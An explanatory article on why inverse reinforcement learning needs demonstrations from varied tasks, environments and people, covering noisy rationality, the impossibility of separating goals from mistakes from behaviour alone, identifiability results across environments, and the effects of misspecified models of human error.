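# Why models of human behaviour need demonstrations from varied tasks, environments and people

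## What models of human behaviour are for and what their data must cover

A model of human behaviour is a description, today usually a computer program, of how people act in a given situation. Economists use such models to forecast how buyers will respond to a new tax. Developers of AI systems use them to work out what people want, because most goals, even a properly cleaned table, are hard to specify in writing. Instead, people demonstrate the task or pick the better of two results, and a program infers the goal from their behaviour. This inference relies on an assumption about how good people are at getting what they want and how they fail. People fail in different ways, so an assumption that fits one task, setting or group may be wrong for another.

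Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use the example of a graduate student to show how an observer can misjudge a person's goals. The student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes the student is a competent planner would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. The better explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. An observer who instead assumes the wrong bias, such as an excessive preference for immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

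The planning fallacy is well documented. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would submit. Leaving out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, the average prediction was 33.9 days and the average time taken was 55.5 days, a difference of 21.6 days. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had given as their most accurate prediction, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. The average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, was 22.6 days, only slightly more than the average delay, so nearly all the error came from students finishing later than they predicted.

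### The parts of the problem

The record of what the student did on each day of that month is a demonstration, and the student is the demonstrator. The task is what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, here a finished paper. The environment consists of the possible situations (pages written, days left), the available actions (write, or do something else) and what those actions cause (how many pages an evening yields). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward function describes what the demonstrator is trying to achieve by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed this way of setting out the problem separately (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

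One part is still missing, the procedure by which a person gets from goals to actions. This is the planner, and it includes all the person's flaws. Shah and colleagues write the relation as

π = D(w, r)

where the planner D takes an environment w and a reward function r and returns a policy π. The student's false belief about how fast the pages will come belongs to D. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer r from observed behaviour. The observer sees samples of π and, in the simplest case, knows w. Everything then hangs on D, which nobody sees.

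Suboptimality is any gap between what a person does and what would best serve that person's goals. Some of it is random, like a slip of the finger, and some is systematic bias, which leans in a predictable direction. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model investors in financial markets, is based on the same distinction.

### Noisy rationality

The standard assumption about D is that people choose better actions more often, with random errors. It goes by the names of noisy rationality and Boltzmann rationality, and its formula is

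P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in situation s. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Dividing the exponential for each available action by the sum of all of them gives probabilities that add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action.

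Suppose an evening of writing is worth 3 to the student and an evening off is worth 2. With two actions, the probability of writing depends only on β and the difference between these values, so it is 1/(1 + exp(−β × 1)). At β = 0 the student chooses at random and writes on half of evenings. At β = 1 the student writes on 73% of evenings, at β = 3 on 95%, and at β = 10 on all but about one evening in 20,000.

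Inference reverses this calculation. An observer who sees the student write on 73 evenings out of 100, and who assumes β = 1, concludes that writing is worth 1 more than an evening off. With β = 2, the same record gives a difference of 0.5. The choice of β therefore changes how strong a preference seems to be, which is a tolerable problem. Systematic bias causes a worse one. No β of zero or above makes the worse action more likely than the better one, so the observer concludes that people value most whatever they do most often. Suppose a student cares more about the paper but takes 73 evenings off out of 100 because they believe there is plenty of time. The observer concludes that the student prefers evenings off, and becomes surer of this after watching another hundred evenings.

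Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show the same weakness in a case where the goal is already known. A commuter has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. Noisy rationality still gives B as the most likely choice on day five, because its formula makes each choice depend only on the present situation, so past choices carry no information about the next one. Most people would bet on A. Laidlaw and Dragan instead treat the person as having picked a whole policy, which may or may not be the best one, and sticking to it, so the first four days count as evidence about the fifth.

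Noisy rationality is still used because it is simple and because people are often close enough to rational for it to work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists more principled defences, including that the formula assumes as little as possible beyond certain constraints set by the observed behaviour, but also calls for richer alternatives. Noisy rationality is also built into the training of chatbots. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model, a program that estimates how good people would judge an answer to be. The two-action formula above usually links the scores to the choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that developers typically fix a single β for all annotators and all comparisons, which treats every error as noise of the same size. They lower β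 wherever a second language model judges that a cognitive bias probably shaped the annotator's choice. For robots, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of the task, since a person may take care over one and neglect another. Both methods relax the assumption, but a low β only gives a doubtful choice less weight. It does not reveal what the person would have chosen without the bias.

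### Copying, predicting and inferring goals

A program can use a demonstration to copy a person, predict what they will do, or help them. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that copies the student will also start a month early and miss the deadline. A program that predicts the student's behaviour can warn the supervisor that the paper will be late. To help the student finish on time, a program must identify that as the student's goal.

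A program that copies or predicts a person's behaviour can be judged by whether its output matches what the person did. Mistakes are part of the behaviour to reproduce, so nobody has to label them. Rawat and Rust note that imitation learning, the technical name for copying, can recover a person's policy from enough pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions were good. Inferred goals cannot be checked this way, because someone has to decide which parts of the behaviour express what the person wants and which parts are error. Matching the behaviour more closely does not settle that question, and a 2018 proof shows that even unlimited records of behaviour cannot settle it.

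A model can therefore predict very well and still have the goal wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow without capturing what they value. In a 2017 post on misspecified models (models whose assumptions rule out the true process behind the behaviour), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how the work leads to it could easily score lower, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would then keep the model with the wrong goal.

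One reason to infer people's goals, even though their behaviour is much easier to check, is that the goals may well still hold when the environment changes and a copied policy may no longer apply. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) states that copying works where data are plentiful and the new cases resemble the old. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners wanted under the high tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. On a larger scale, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

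Predicting behaviour in a new environment from people's goals also requires a planner, and a wrong planner ruins the prediction. Prediction of this kind therefore needs a theory of error too, so the claim that only goal inference needs one is certain to hold only in situations the data already cover.

### Tasks, environments and demonstrators

Behavioural data can vary in what people are trying to do, the setting they do it in, and who they are. With two options for each, the combinations form a grid of eight cells. In the grid below, a researcher has observed only graduate students writing papers to a firm deadline.

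| Demonstrators and task | Firm deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students, writing a paper | data | none |
| Graduate students, renovating a flat | none | none |
| Retired engineers, writing a paper | none | none |
| Retired engineers, renovating a flat | none | none |

Three of the empty cells differ from the full one in one respect, three in two respects, and one in all three. Filming another thousand graduate students adds depth, which is the amount of data from each source, but does not add breadth, which is the number of different tasks, environments or groups.

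A model deserves trust when it correctly predicts what people will do, and correctly infers what they are trying to achieve, in cells that supplied no data. Researchers can test the predictions by holding a cell back and measuring the transfer error, which is the model's prediction error on a data source it was not fitted to. Inferred goals are harder to test because nobody observes a reward function directly. Researchers can instead simulate demonstrators whose goals they wrote themselves, as Shah and colleagues did in all their experiments, or ask human judges what a person seems to want, as Evans and colleagues did. But simulated people make only the kinds of errors a programmer thought of, and human judges can be mistaken.

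Work on the planning fallacy shows how much a bias can change from one situation to another. Buehler and colleagues found over-optimistic forecasts for a variety of academic and everyday tasks, so the bias generalises to some extent. But it disappeared when they told people to connect their forecasts with relevant past experiences, and it reversed when people forecast how long somebody else would take, which they overestimated. A program that had learned from the thesis students to add three weeks to every estimate would have made the forecasts about other people worse.

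Shah and colleagues' method assumes that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, which they call a strong assumption. They write that people probably plan alike across variations of one task but are likely to have different biases in different tasks, where they may use different rules of thumb. Only data from several tasks and environments can show how similar they must be for the assumption to hold. People also change as they learn, but according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model human error treated the person's policy as fixed.

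### Where the concern came from

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a post titled *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thought that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, finding any reasonable account of what that person wants was still a wide-open problem. Simple models of human error might, in his view, be enough for narrow domains such as driving from one place to another (the Google Maps result is one such success), but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He wrote that "the error model isn't an afterthought", because a machine meant to do better than human experts has to identify which parts of their behaviour to leave out.

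Christiano also expected ordinary progress in AI to make it fairly good at predicting human behaviour without addressing the question of goals. His expectation about prediction has largely been met, with qualifications. *BehaviorBench* (2026) finds that leading general-purpose language models now predict individuals well, although models built specially for behavioural data are strong at reproducing the spread of answers across a population. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that training a raw language model to be an assistant tends to make it a less accurate model of people.

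Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built specific errors into their model of planning. Their simulated agents could hold false beliefs, and could discount a reward at delay d by the factor 1/(1 + kd), a curve under which people make plans that they later abandon. One agent sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. In a set of three episodes, the agent ate donuts twice and reached the café once, yet the program calculated a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same episodes, 54% agreed that it preferred the café. With a margin of seven points either way, that is hard to tell from an even split, so it supports a probability near one half better than it supports a preference for the café. A separate experiment with 120 people provides stronger evidence, because they rated temptation highest as an explanation for the detour.

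The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommended $227,212 for this line of work. The plan included tests on real-world data, but both papers from the project listed in *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) rely on small constructed scenarios.

Four years later, Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on inferring human preferences, went looking for real data. On 21 April 2020, in *Databases of human behaviour and preferences?*, Armstrong (2020) asked readers of the AI Alignment Forum for records of more than a thousand real people making non-trivial decisions in fairly simple circumstances. The replies suggested recordings of Minecraft play, Netflix ratings, chess, eBay bids, online poker and dating sites. One suggested data set on human decision-making appeared to have fewer than 300 participants. Another respondent reported winning a 2018 contest on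 building a data set of human values by arguing that the approach would not work. Armstrong's threshold was a number of people, and most of the suggestions could meet it many times over while filling only one cell of the grid. A million film ratings, for example, come from one task on one website, and the people who gave them are all customers of the same company.

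## Why one environment cannot separate goals from mistakes

More film ratings from the same website would show more precisely how its customers rate films, but not which ratings reflect what they enjoy and which are errors of judgement. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can never show this.

### Any goal can explain any behaviour

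According to a theorem presented at a conference in 2018, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy. In the equation π = D(w, r), the observer sees only the policy π, and can therefore pick any reward function r and choose a planner D to match.

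The student with the late paper may have underestimated the work, or may have wanted to miss the deadline. The student may also have wanted to learn the cello, but have a planner that produces a late paper whatever the goal. The third explanation is absurd, but it fits that month's record as well as the other two.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the complete policy and can therefore predict every action, so a longer record would add nothing. Records from other environments do not help by themselves either, because the planner takes the environment as an input. A planner that ignores goals can still return the observed policy in each environment, such as one for writing papers and another for renovating flats. Extra environments help only if the observer assumes something about how the planner works across them.

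No policy is safe for a machine that must act on the person's behalf. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its loss, compared with the best achievable result, is at least half the worst loss possible in that environment.

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do, does not rule out contrived ones such as a planner that ignores goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest. In the first, the student wants nothing and the planner just contains the observed policy. In the second, the student wanted to do everything they did at the moment they did it, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the third, the student hated every action they took, and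 the planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each of these programs is barely longer than the policy, and no correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy.

If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true reward function and add an instruction to the true planner to reverse it back before planning, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use a preference for short programs to distinguish what a person wants from what that person most wants to avoid.

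Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They support this by listing what a realistic planner would have to contain, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a buyer will offer, and why it shifts offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. Program length also depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages in which operations like reversing a sign are short. But the sign reversal does not depend on the conjecture, and it already shows that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to find the goal.

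At least one assumption about people must therefore come from outside the behavioural record. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions. They infer that people share them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Noisy rationality is one such assumption. Methods that learn the planner from data also need assumptions.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

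A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that data from one environment do not make the reward function identifiable, even if the observer is right that the person follows noisy rationality and knows the person's β. They also worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible.

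Their result needs four more symbols. T(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in situation s, or state s for short, leads to state s'. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step the person has to wait for it. The value v(s) is everything the person can expect from state s onwards, allowing for the fact that they will go on choosing noisily. And λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means more noise. Noisy rationality then gives

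π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s)) / λ), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

and the sum runs over all the states s' that might come next. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

The observer knows everything on the right except v. Cao and colleagues show that for any v, the formula returns a reward function that leads to exactly the observed policy, so one number per state remains free. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. More data of the same kind cannot supply the missing n.

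The formula leaves this freedom because a frequent action must be good overall, but its frequency does not show how much of the benefit is immediate and how much comes later, from the place it leads to.

For example, a person in a two-storey building's lift presses "stay" or "switch" every minute, and the lift stays or changes floors accordingly. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the record, the person presses the button that leads to the top floor 71% of the time ("switch" on the ground floor, "stay" on the top floor). Here are two reward functions that fit this record.

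| Explanation | Ground, stay | Ground, switch | Top, stay | Top, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes being on the top floor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Likes pressing the button for the top floor | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first row, being upstairs is worth 1 more than being downstairs, but the benefit arrives a minute later and so counts for 0.9. In the second row, the benefit is 0.9 and arrives at once. Both rows give a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or 71%, on either floor, so more observations in this building cannot separate them.

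Random errors help an observer infer a person's reward function, because how often the person chooses the worse action shows how strongly they prefer the better one. Someone who never erred would show only which action is best, leaving the reward function much less certain. But these choices may not be errors. According to Rawat and Rust, economists derive the same formula for people who always choose the best action but respond to temporary circumstances that the observer cannot see. Someone who presses "switch" on the top floor may have slipped, or may be going back for an umbrella left downstairs.

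Two approaches avoid the need for a second building. One is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. This rules out the button explanation, but we cannot confirm from the record that the assumption is true. The other is to use a deadline. Suppose the building closes at a known time and nothing afterwards counts. In the last minute, a person who likes the top floor has no reason to prefer either button and presses each half the time, while a person who likes the button still presses it 71% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the rewards stay the same throughout, the final payoff is known, and the available actions lead through sufficiently varied sequences of states, then the changes in behaviour as time runs out identify the reward function up to a constant, without a change of environment.

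### What a second environment adds

In a second building the lift is faulty and carries out the other command with probability p = 0.2. The right button now takes the person to the top floor 80% of the time, and the wrong one does so 20% of the time. Choosing the right button therefore raises the chance of reaching the top floor by 60 percentage points instead of 100, so a person who likes the top floor presses it less often, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.54)), or 63%. A person who likes the button itself still presses it 71% of the time. One demonstrator in each building is enough to tell the explanations apart, given a sufficiently long record.

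*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned an earlier condition of Cao and colleagues into a test that a computer can run. The reward formula holds in both environments, each with its own policy and its own values v. Both versions must give the same reward, so setting them equal removes r and leaves linear equations for the unknown values. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change behaviour. The reward function is therefore identifiable up to a constant if and only if 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent, meaning that the matrix of coefficients has rank 2|S| − 1.

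For each action, the matrix has two blocks of the form I − γT side by side, one for each environment. Here I is the identity matrix and T holds the transition probabilities for that action in that environment. For the two lifts, with γ = 0.9 in both buildings and p = 0.2 in the second, the coefficients are as follows.

| State and action | Value of ground, building 1 | Value of top, building 1 | Value of ground, building 2 | Value of top, building 2 |
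|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Top, stay | 0 | 0.1 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| Ground, switch | 1 | −0.9 | 0.82 | −0.72 |
| Top, switch | −0.9 | 1 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

The first three rows are linearly independent, and the last equals the first plus the second minus the third, so the rank is 3. This is the required 2 × 2 − 1, so the reward is determined up to a constant. When p = 0, the two right-hand columns duplicate the two left-hand ones and the rank drops to 2. Adding more demonstrators in identical buildings does not raise the rank.

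An observer can also compare different people instead of different buildings. Rolland and colleagues show that two demonstrators in one environment can be enough if they discount the future differently and the observer knows by how much. Suppose a second person, with γ = 0.5, is in the first building. If they like the top floor as much as the first person did, they press its button 62% of the time, because they care less about where they will be in a minute. If they like the button itself, they still press it 71% of the time.

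With unlimited data, almost any difference between environments seems to be enough. Rolland and colleagues drew random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. But real records are finite, so the size of the difference matters a great deal. If the second lift fails only 1% of the time, the rank is still 3, but the two explanations predict 70.7% and 71.1%. The observer needs about 60,000 recorded choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. If the lift fails 20% of the time, fewer than 150 are enough.

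In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case in which the rank condition holds, yet the exact negative of the true reward function fits the demonstrators in both environments almost perfectly. The demonstrators prefer one of two states, but their actions have no influence on where they end up in the first environment and almost none in the second, so they would behave much the same whatever they wanted. A machine trained on the negated reward function would head for the wrong state in a third environment where actions do matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are, based on angles between the sets of reward changes that each one leaves undetected. They prove that when two environments differ enough by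 this measure, a reward function that nearly fits the demonstrators in both will also work nearly as well as the true one in any other environment.

### Choosing which environments to use

If some environments reveal more than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked how few environments an experimenter needs to identify the demonstrator's rewards, if the experimenter can build any environment on a given set of states. The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament to find the best state. In each round, the states are paired and the demonstrator can stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state. In each remaining state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and entering a lottery that leads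 to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds for all these states in parallel until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. Each state's final odds give its reward on a scale from worst to best.

The number of environments needed to infer the rewards of d states to within ε grows only with log(d/ε). A thousand states take about 27 environments for an error of at most one hundredth of the reward scale. This requires a demonstrator who never errs, a complete view of the policy in every environment, and rewards that depend only on the state. The result is best read as proof that, when the planner is known, the ambiguity comes from using a single environment rather than from the problem itself.

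Most experimenters have a fixed list of environments to choose from. Amin and Singh propose that they always pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, even if the demonstrator responds in the least informative way. This greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to come close to the same guarantee. They tested it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. One of their drawings shows why. An agent that always walks to square x may also like square y, but nobody can tell until walls make y much closer than x.

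Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment in which they expect their current estimate of the reward function to perform worst. In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, two demonstrations in each of three layouts chosen this way revealed all the goals and lava. Three random layouts did not, and repeating one layout revealed only the nearest goal. They then compared methods on simulated movement tasks, giving each method 50 demonstrations. The scores below come from versions of each task that no method had seen, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for matching the demonstrator.

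| Source of the 50 demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, inferred reward | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments, inferred reward | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment, inferred reward | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| One environment, copied behaviour | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

All the demonstrators were programs. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking machines, the whole gain came from spreading the demonstrations over several environments, and choosing those environments carefully added nothing. In the maze, the whole gain came from the careful choice. None of this can be treated as a general rule, because in Swimmer, plain copying from one environment beat every method that inferred a reward.

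The newest method, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration wherever one would add the most information about rewards that are still uncertain. The paper proves that the loss from using the inferred reward function, in the worst of the available environments, shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial cycling, this rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In any other environment, a further error remains if behaviour there depends on a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. Only a better set of environments can remove that error, however many demonstrations are collected.

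In tests on 100 random mazes, a version of the method without the initial cycling did as well with 20 demonstrations in chosen mazes as with 100 collected by taking the mazes in turn. The proof does not cover this version. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also varied how different the available environments were. When all of them revealed the same things, choosing made no difference. When they were all about equally different, taking turns was nearly as good as choosing, and both were far better than staying in one environment. Choosing helped most when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

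Villin and colleagues' program often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed such mazes as useless. The two groups disagree because they expect different behaviour from the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues simulate an agent that wanders evenly when it can reach nothing of value, which shows that no reachable square is better than another. A person in such a maze is more likely to get annoyed and stop, so the maze could give misleading data in practice even though it is highly informative in theory.

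The same approach extends to comparisons. In *CRED* (2026), a robot chooses an environment, generates two routes through it and asks a person which is better. The same route may cross grass in one environment and gravel in another, so the choice of environment determines which preferences the robot can learn from the answer.

### What more environments cannot fix

Some features of the world, such as the weather or the stock market, change regardless of what a person does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes a variable like this, the reward function is not identifiable, even up to a constant, however many demonstrators the observer watches. Suppose a farmer enjoys sunny days. The farmer gets the same sunshine under every policy, so this preference never affects the farmer's choices. The missing information does no harm until someone gains control over the variable. A machine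 that could influence the weather would have no evidence about which weather the farmer wanted.

Behaviour can often be predicted even when the reward function cannot be identified. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid while wind pushed it in random directions. After four demonstrators, each with a different pattern of wind, the reward function was still ambiguous, but any reward function that fitted them all also produced the best policy for other wind patterns. Further demonstrators added nothing. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identification required 799. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities from the firm's accounts, the same two environments identified it exactly.

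These theorems also assume that everyone has the same reward function and that the observer knows the planner. In the example of the two lifts, suppose the person in the first building values the top floor at 1, and a different person, in the building with the faulty lift, values it at 1.67. Both then press the button for the top floor 71% of the time. An observer who assumes they share a reward function concludes that both like pressing the button and neither cares about the floor, which is wrong about both of them. The rank is still 3, and more data only make the observer more confident in this conclusion.

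A difference in planners has the same effect. If the second person values the top floor at 1 but chooses more carefully, with β = 1.67 instead of 1, the figure is again 71%. Recording the same people in both buildings would rule out different goals as the explanation, but not different levels of care, because people may well pay more attention to the buttons of a lift they know to be faulty.

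## What a wrong model of human error does to the inferred goal

In the example of the two lifts, the observer got both people's goals wrong by overlooking that one person chose more carefully than the other. No observer has a complete model of how people err, so it matters how wrong the inferred goal is when the model is somewhat wrong. Published answers range from slightly wrong to completely wrong, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the observer already knows.

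### Treating a biased person as merely noisy

Suppose a person can walk to a nearby prize, which they value at 2, or to a distant one. An observer thinks it equally likely that the person values the distant prize at 4 or at 1. The person looks only a few steps ahead and never notices the distant prize, so they always take the nearby one. An observer who knew this would still give each value a 50% chance after seeing the choice.

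An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 calculates that somebody who valued the distant prize at 4 would take the nearby one only 12% of the time, compared with 73% for somebody who valued the distant prize at 1. After seeing the person take the nearby prize three times, this observer gives the value 4 a probability of 0.4%. If the true value is 4, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

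Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They took the calculation an ideal planner uses to value each situation and changed one step at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner. An optimist, for example, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a person with an illusion of control treats the most likely outcome as more certain than it is. They ran these planners in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer treated the biased planners as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its starting guess. Using the wrong model of a planner harmed inference far more than using the right model of a planner whose bias made its goal hard to infer.

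A bias can make the goal easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the observer began with four equally likely reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward function was, so the observer's typical probability for the true one stayed at 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. This difference raised the typical probability to about 50%. In the random environments, seven of the eight kinds of imperfection, all except a distorted perception of gains and losses, could reveal more about the goal than perfect planning did, at some strength and with enough data.

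Taking full advantage of a bias requires a precise model of it, but a rough model often works better than assuming noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was frequently good enough. Results were better than under assumed noise even when the model confused a hard limit on how far ahead the person looks with a steep discount on later rewards, which are both forms of short-sightedness.

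All this evidence comes from simulated people, partly because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person. Asking real people what they want would not be a reliable check, because the same biases may distort their answers.

### Overestimating how reliably people choose

An observer who correctly assumes that people make only random errors still has to choose β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks an option worth 1 less to them than the best one available. Under the true reward function, noisy rationality gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 37% at β = 1 but about one in 22,000 at β = 10. An observer who assumes β = 10 will therefore almost rule out the true reward function after a single such error.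 Underestimating β only leaves the observer less certain than they could be. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting explanations whatever β the observer assumes.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β. They give the demonstrator a known goal, record some responses, and choose the β that fits them best. In simulated grids, this worked almost as well as knowing the true β when the demonstrators were noisily rational. It also helped with two systematic biases, short-sightedness and a fixation on the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimism.

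They explain part of the difference by how well a fitted β carries over from one goal to another. For short-sighted agents, the best-fitting β was nearly the same for every goal, but for optimists it varied, so a value measured on one goal was a poor guide to the next. Even a stable β that fits well does not guarantee that the observer can infer the goal. One extremely short-sighted agent fitted noisy rationality almost perfectly, with nearly the same β for every goal, but the observer could not identify what it wanted because almost every goal fitted equally well.

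Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. For each goal, the researchers fitted β to the responses for the other four goals. The fitted values worked better than the default of β = 1 for demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The same person can therefore need different values of β for demonstrations and comparisons. But all the goals belonged to one navigation game, so the study does not show that a fitted β would work in a different task.

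*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applied the same idea within a single type of feedback. A robot collects some demonstrations without guiding the person, then points out features they may have neglected and collects more. The method assumes the person's goal stays the same, but uses separate β values for demonstrations given before and after the prompt. The researchers tuned these values on simulated feedback.

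Inferring a goal from people's comparisons also requires a model of how they choose. Under the usual formula, people tend to prefer whichever of two recorded sequences has the higher total reward. They might instead judge by regret, meaning how far each sequence falls short of the best possible from its starting point.

Suppose a commuter who dislikes driving watches two clips. In clip A, a car drives for five minutes along the shortest route home but doesn't get there before the clip ends. In clip B, a car starts two minutes from home, takes a wrong turn and arrives after four minutes. If the commuter judges by regret, they prefer A, because the driver in B wasted two minutes. Now suppose an observer assumes that the commuter prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and the only unknown is x, the reward for each minute of driving. The totals are 5x for A and 4x for B, so the observer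 infers from the preference for A that x is positive and the commuter enjoys driving.

### Which errors each standard assumption tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly how far people can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. They assumed the observer has unlimited data and applied two tests. The weaker test requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one in the environment where the observer watched the person. The stricter test also requires it to rank all other policies correctly.

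| What the observer assumes | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is true |
| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as the best actions are always the most frequent | Only a wrong β |
| Noisy rationality in people who allow for their own future errors | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong amount of noise |

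Assuming noisy rationality is therefore much safer than assuming that people never err. It can handle any pattern of slips, as long as the best action is still the most common one. But it fails when a systematic bias makes a worse action more common, as such biases often do. For example, it fails for the student who cares more about the paper but still takes 73 evenings off out of 100.

None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions cause. This is because the data always leave one number per state undetermined, as Cao and colleagues proved. Changing these numbers does not affect which policy is best in that environment, provided the observer has the right discount factor and transition probabilities. If either is wrong, the changes no longer cancel out, and some of the reward functions that fit the data favour the wrong policy.

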